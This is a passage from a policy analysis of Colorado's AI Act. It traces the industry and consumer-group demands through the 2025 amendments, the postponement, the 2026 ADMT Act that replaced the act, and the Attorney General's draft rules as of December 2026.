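The trade groups also tried to limit the rules that Weiser was then consulting on. Their draft let him implement and enforce the act but not add to its requirements. They invoked the nondelegation doctrine, which limits how far a legislature can hand its lawmaking power to the executive. They wrote in one note that the act's open-ended grant of authority "could be" unconstitutional in Colorado and in another that it "would be", but cited no case in either.

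The argument had some basis. Under the act, companies would gain the presumption of reasonable care only if they also met "any additional requirements or obligations" in the Attorney General's rules, and the act did not specify what these were. But it also confined his rules to what was necessary to implement and enforce the act, and it named six subjects for them, so the power looks less open-ended than the groups suggested.

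The Colorado Department of Law had asked which additional requirements a company should meet to earn the presumption, but under the joint draft Weiser could not have imposed any. BSA left the rulemaking power intact, and in May it had encouraged policymakers to use the rules to make the law more workable. The coalition listed the power among the provisions it wanted to keep, although it described that power only as authority to interpret and clarify the law.

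### Exemptions for lenders, health care and small businesses

Consumer lenders, represented by the American Financial Services Association (AFSA), had objected to the act from the start. In AFSA's *SB24-205, Industry Concerns* (2024), a letter of 24 May, industry groups told Governor Polis that legislators had left "the overwhelming majority" of their concerns unaddressed.

The act exempted banks and credit unions under equivalent supervision, and the joint draft extended that exemption to their service providers. Its sponsors reasoned that lending models already faced federal oversight and the bias requirements of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the federal law against discrimination in credit.

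A separate clause went much further, exempting every creditor subject to that federal law without requiring equivalent rules on AI. Since nearly all businesses that regularly extend credit count as creditors, this would have removed most lending from the Colorado law. Read literally, the clause would also have exempted a bank's hiring software, because it applied to the company and not just to its lending. The federal credit law would not have protected the bank's job applicants.

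The act exempted health care providers and insurers covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, when they gave AI-generated recommendations that took effect only if a health professional acted on them and that were "not considered to be high risk". This exemption had little effect, since most of the act's duties applied only to high-risk systems. The joint draft seems to have deleted the exemption's conditions. If so, hospitals and health insurers would have been entirely exempt, even when they used AI to decide who received care.

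The coalition wanted fewer exemptions. It complained that the small-business threshold of 50 employees was far higher than those in other civil-rights, labour and consumer laws. The main federal law against employment discrimination covers employers with 15 or more employees. The coalition also argued that small companies should lose the exemption if they used AI on large numbers of people. Otherwise, a property manager with 40 employees could screen thousands of tenants without doing its own assessment of the system. Neither BSA nor the sponsors of the joint draft proposed changing the threshold.

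### The first request for delay

The joint draft moved the act's start date from 1 February 2026 to 1 February 2027. The only explanation was a note that this would extend the date by one year. The "key proposals" that Champoux presented to the task force on behalf of the three groups did not include a delay, so it may not have been a priority for the groups at that stage.

Chamber of Progress pressed harder for a delay, asking the task force to recommend one "at a minimum" so that businesses and consumers could prepare for changing policies. It said the approaching deadline had already created uncertainty in Colorado's technology sector, and that extending the law to more businesses would be "a recipe for chaos" because they would have even less time. It also wanted legislators to replace the act's general approach with sector-specific policies, so for Chamber of Progress a delay would have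 given opponents time to rewrite the law as well as companies time to comply with it. BSA kept the 2026 date in its redline.

The coalition does not seem to have answered the request at the time. Neither its slides nor the Consumer Reports account of its letter mentions a delay. EPIC wrote that the signatories wanted lawmakers to strengthen the act before it took effect in 2026, which suggests they were still planning around the original date.

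## How the demands fared, from the 2025 amendments to the 2026 replacement

The legislative task force published its report in 2025. That spring, the Colorado General Assembly took up SB 25-318, *Concerning consumer protections in interactions with artificial intelligence systems*, a bill to amend the Colorado AI Act before it took effect. The bill combined requests from both camps.

### The failed compromise of 2025

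The bill adopted much of the wording industry had sought. It redefined algorithmic discrimination as any use of AI that breaks an existing local, state or federal law against discrimination. The joint industry draft had proposed almost the same definition to the task force, without local law. The bill also limited housing decisions to buying or renting a primary residence, as the joint draft had. Developers and deployers would no longer have had to report discrimination risks to the Attorney General. Developers would also have lost their duty to warn customers, a change BSA had wanted but the joint draft apparently had not proposed. Under a provision close to BSA's purpose test, the maker of a general-purpose system could have avoided a developer's duties by not promoting the system for consequential decisions, or by forbidding that use in its contracts.

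The public-interest coalition did best on impact assessments. It had asked for them to cover four risks besides discrimination, and the bill added all four, though it covered privacy by referring to breaches of the Colorado Privacy Act. The bill also required deployers to tell consumers more. It gave examples of a "narrow procedural task", such as renaming files or detecting duplicate applications, which partly met Consumer Reports' complaint that the act did not define the phrase.

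Other changes matched neither side's papers. The bill removed the duty of reasonable care, but its summary doesn't list the ban on discriminatory systems that the coalition wanted in its place. It widened the exemption for small deployers, although neither industry draft had changed the threshold and the coalition already thought it too generous. It also ended appeals in "competitive" decisions, where one person's success means another's rejection. If 400 people applied for one job, the 399 who were rejected could not have appealed.

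The overlap suggests that whoever drafted the bill knew the task-force papers, since the four added risks are hard to explain otherwise. But the bill's summary does not credit any group or mention the comments to the Attorney General.

Consumer and labour groups kept defending the 2024 text. Consumer Reports' undated *CR joins allies in explaining what to know about Colorado’s AI law* introduces a two-page paper for legislators, written with the Colorado AFL-CIO, the Center for Democracy & Technology, ACLU Colorado and Towards Justice. Consumer Reports cited its May 2024 survey of more than 2,000 adults, in which overwhelming majorities wanted explanations and a right to correct errors when AI drives hiring decisions. The joint draft would have removed both protections.

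### Weiser's testimony and the postponement

On 5 May 2025 Attorney General Phil Weiser told a Senate committee that SB 25-318 was "inadequate". Weiser (2025), in *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318*, asked legislators to delay the act by a year if they could not fix the bill before the session ended. The same day, state and city leaders, including Governor Polis and Denver Mayor Mike Johnston, called for a delay in a joint letter.

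The bill would have delayed enforcement until 1 January 2027, eleven months after the original start, so Weiser objected mainly to its contents. He suggested that deployers might at first only disclose their use of AI in consequential decisions. Developers would do any impact assessments, because they design products for expected uses that could lead to discrimination. He wanted to exempt start-ups no more than five years old with no more than $10 million in capital and $5 million in revenue. He also worried that policing so many deployers would create "a massive enforcement challenge" for his department.

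None of the main task-force papers had proposed this arrangement. The trade groups wanted fewer assessments, and BSA, whose members are mostly developers, had left the duty with its members' customers. There is also little reason to trace Weiser's position to the comments his office had collected. He did not mention them in his testimony, though he did recall the June 2024 promise to revise the law. That promise already included shifting the focus from deployers to developers, and he had warned about broad duties on deployers in his speech on the day the comment period opened.

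SB 25-318 failed, so the start date stayed at 1 February 2026. Legislators returned to the start date in a special session in August 2025. According to Plural Policy's bill-tracking page *SB 25B-004* (2025), the Senate passed a new bill on 25 August, the House passed it the next day, and Polis signed it on 28 August. Its title was "Increase Transparency for Algorithmic Systems", but the enacted version only moved the start date to 30 June 2026.

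The trade groups behind the joint draft had asked for a one-year delay and got five months. That still gave anyone who wanted a different law enough time to seek one in the 2026 regular session, which ended before the new effective date.

### The working group, the lawsuit and the replacement

Polis convened the Colorado AI Policy Work Group to address objections to the act. On 17 March 2026 the group proposed a new framework, with his strong support, according to Mayer Brown's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes An Updated Framework* (2026). Legislators introduced SB 26-189, the ADMT Act, on 1 May. The Senate passed it on 7 May, the House passed it on 9 May, and Polis signed it on 14 May, according to FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Critics had complained that the legislature rushed the 2024 act. The replacement passed both chambers in little more than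 a week, though the work group's proposal had been public since March.

By then the AI company xAI had also sued Weiser over the old act, and enforcement stopped on 27 April. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) says a federal court issued a temporary restraining order, while the website Tech Jacks Solutions reports that Weiser agreed to a stay. Both could be true if Weiser accepted the court's order. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* adds that a Trump administration executive order challenging state AI laws had complicated matters.

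Accounts of the rewrite credit different influences. The Future of Privacy Forum (2026) wrote that the law includes several revisions the working group recommended. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* points to criticism that the old duties would stifle innovation, an objection industry had raised since before Polis signed the 2024 act. Tech Jacks Solutions lists corporate lobbying, the working group and the xAI suit together. This makes it hard to isolate the effect of any comment filed in late 2024, even where the new text gives a group what it asked for.

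| In the 2024 act | In the ADMT Act | Nearest demand of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of reasonable care | Dropped | The coalition wanted a ban on discriminatory systems instead |
| Impact assessments and risk programmes | Dropped | Further than either industry draft went |
| Reporting discrimination to the Attorney General | Dropped | Both industry drafts |
| Correction of data and appeal to a human | Kept, with new conditions | The coalition wanted to keep them; the joint draft would have removed them |
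| Coverage of legal services | Dropped | Apparently the joint draft |
| No right to cure | 60 days to fix a violation | The joint draft asked for 90 |
| No private right of action | Unchanged | The joint draft |
| Exemptions for deployers with fewer than 50 employees | Dropped | The coalition wanted a narrower exemption |

The last row is a smaller victory for the coalition than it looks. The new law applies to organisations of any size, including nonprofits (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026). But the old exemption had mostly spared small companies from risk programmes and impact assessments, and *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* (Davis Polk, 2026) lists both among the duties the legislature removed for everyone.

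The remaining requirements are mostly about disclosure. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, a deployer must give notice before using a covered system, but a prominent public notice or a nearby link is enough. If the decision goes against the person, the deployer has 30 days to describe the decision and the system's role in it. The deployer must also explain how to get further details, including the system's name and developer and the sources of the personal data.

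The person can then ask for wrong data to be corrected and for a human to reconsider the decision. The reviewer must have the authority to override the decision, must look at the primary evidence and must not simply default to the system's output. These requirements are stricter than those of the old right of appeal. However, deployers must provide a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", whereas the 2024 test was technical feasibility. The right to correct data also doesn't require anyone to correct a prediction or a score.

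Lenders got much less than the blanket exemption in the joint draft. A notice under federal credit law satisfies the ADMT Act only if it also contains what the Act requires. Developers did better, because they have to document known risks and harmful uses but no longer the "reasonably foreseeable" ones that the trade groups had objected to.

### What "materially influence" means

The ADMT Act applies to technology that processes personal data and produces output, such as a score or ranking, "used to make, guide, or assist" a decision about someone. This definition is closer to the California wording that the coalition recommended in 2024 than to either industry draft. It covers technology whether or not it "infers" how to produce its output, so ordinary statistical software can qualify.

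The limit comes from a second test. The technology must *materially influence* a consequential decision, which means that two things are true:

- its output is a "non-de minimis" factor in the decision, meaning more than a negligible one
- its output affects the outcome, "including by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying", or otherwise meaningfully altering how the decision is made

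Incidental, trivial and clerical uses do not count. The second condition resembles BSA's "alters the outcome", whereas the 2024 act required only that the output *could* alter it. But the listed examples suggest broader coverage. An employer who uses a tool to rank 400 applicants and reads only the top 50 has let the ranking constrain the choice. If the employer reads all 400 with the rank beside each name, whether the use counts depends on how much the rank mattered, which an applicant cannot see.

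The new law also excludes routine scheduling and workflow management unless they materially influence something like eligibility or pay. It will therefore often not cover software that assigns shifts, which the 2024 act could have covered.

### Why BSA opposed a narrower law

BSA wrote to the chair of the Senate committee on 5 May 2026, four days after legislators introduced SB 189. *Significant Concerns with Liability Regime and Definitions in SB 189* (BSA, 2026) welcomed the end of reporting to the Attorney General and the shorter list of developer disclosures. It objected mainly that the bill "opens the door" for developers to be liable under the state's anti-discrimination law. A summary by the bill-tracking service BillTrack50 (2026) describes the provision more mildly, as clarifying how fault is assigned in existing discrimination cases without creating new private lawsuits.

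Under the 2024 act, a developer that completed its listed tasks was presumed to have used reasonable care. The replacement removed both the duty of care and the presumption, and addressed developers' share of the blame when a customer's decision turned out to be discriminatory. BSA argued that developers often cannot know how a customer reached a decision. It also praised the duty of care as a flexible standard, "especially when paired with a specific list of actions" for companies to take. The 2024 act, which the legislature was about to repeal, paired the duty with such a list.

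BSA also asked legislators to narrow six definitions, including "materially influences" and "developer". It partly succeeded on "developer". Developers owe documentation only where they marketed, configured, sold or licensed the technology for consequential decisions, or did something similar. This is a purpose test, but the definition of a covered system still depends on use.

### The second round of comments

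The new law required the Attorney General to adopt rules by 1 January 2027 on disclosures after adverse decisions and on correction and human review. It also allowed him to clarify "materially influence". His office, the Colorado Department of Law, again asked for informal comments in *Pre-Rulemaking Considerations for the Automated Decision-Making Technology (Senate Bill 26-189)* (2026). Its first principle, which in 2024 had been to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination, was now to "promote consumer rights". The office also dropped its questions about the cost of impact assessments, which the new law does not require.

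This time the comments to Weiser's office are available, and the industry ones make familiar requests. BSA's *Pre-Rulemaking Considerations for the Automated Decision-Making Technology (Senate Bill 26-189)* (2026), dated 13 July, asks him to limit "materially influence" to outputs that people actually rely on and that alter the outcome. BSA had proposed "alters the outcome" to the task force 19 months earlier. It also asked him to exclude makers of general-purpose tools and to follow California's new regulations, which cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. CCIA (2026), a technology trade group, made the same comparison with California.

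Consumer advocates asked for less than they had in 2024, at least on scope. EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Consumer Federation of America* (2026), which the children's advocacy group Fairplay also joined, supported the definition of "materially influence" as enacted. The groups focused on "consequential decision" and wanted it interpreted broadly enough in the rules to include choosing whom to lay off, placing pupils in special education, and limiting how often patients receive medical care. They also said that a human "rubber stamp" should not exempt a decision from the law.

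EPIC and its partners wanted the notice before a decision to include nearly everything the coalition had listed in 2024, with one change. The coalition had wanted the notice to direct people to the results of the latest impact assessment under the act. Because the law no longer required that assessment, EPIC and its partners asked companies to say whether they had done the assessment that the Colorado Privacy Act requires for some profiling, and how they had weighed the risks.

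### The draft rules

Weiser's office published draft rules on 11 August 2026. In the accompanying notice, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), the office wrote that "many pre-rulemaking comments" had urged it to clarify "materially influence", and that it had drawn on them in drafting two possible standards. The comments it credited were those of 2026.

Under the first standard, a factor was negligible only if its effect was "trifling, trivial, or incidental". Under the second, it was negligible if it was "not a substantial factor", for example because other evidence played a significantly larger role. Both presumed material influence when a decision-maker had seen a score or ranking and the decision agreed with it, but in practice they differed in how a company could rebut that presumption. For the recruiter who reads all 400 applications with the ranks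 in view, an employer under the first standard would want proof of a judgment independent of the ranking, such as a decision the recruiter recorded before seeing it. Under the second, the employer could point to the recruiter's own review, as long as the recruiter had the knowledge and authority to decide and the applications supported the result.

The second standard brought back the phrase "substantial factor", which industry had tried to narrow in 2024. Without the 2024 act's broad definition, the phrase now favoured companies. SIFMA (2026), the securities industry's trade association, supported the second standard and suggested strengthening it.

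The draft rules leaned towards consumers on disclosure. The statute requires a description of the decision and the system's role, but not the reasons for the decision. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would require the "principal reason(s)", and a reference to the company's internal standards would not be enough. A landlord who doubled a tenant's deposit because of a risk score of 82 out of 100 would have to disclose the score and the data behind it. This would restore much of the explanation that the 2024 act had promised and the joint draft had tried to remove.

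The draft also defined "deploy", as BSA had requested in July, though in different words. The office did not say where the definition came from.

### The position in December 2026

The office had promised a revised draft by 23 September and issued one on 6 October. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's response, supported the office's choice of the second standard but objected to the accompanying presumption. If a trained reviewer independently reaches the same conclusion as the software, the rule presumes that the software influenced the reviewer, which the Chamber said "conflates correlation with causation". The objection has merit, but the company holds the evidence of what its reviewer did, and a rejected applicant cannot get it before suing or filing a complaint.

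The Chamber also opposed requirements to name each source of personal data and to hand over final scores on request. It argued that several provisions still went beyond the statute. The trade groups had anticipated this dispute in 2024, when they asked the task force to stop the Attorney General from adding to the law's requirements.

The demand for a delay also returned. The revised draft kept the start date of 1 January 2027, and the office offered only to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. The Chamber replied that such a statement is not binding and asked for at least twelve months after the final rules or, failing that, a grace period or staged deadlines. At the public hearing on 26 October, business groups from technology, banking and other industries complained about the short timetable and possible conflicts with existing laws, according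 to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. EPIC called the proposed rules a positive step, but its counsel, Kara Williams, testified that many of them would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility".

By early December there was no report that the office had adopted final rules. Davis Polk says the law takes effect on 1 January if the Attorney General finishes the required rules by then, but the Department's notice gives the date without any condition. Law360's *What To Know About Colo. AG-Elect Jena Griswold* reports that Griswold, Colorado's Secretary of State, won the November election to succeed Weiser. She will take over enforcement and is not bound by his office's promise of leniency.
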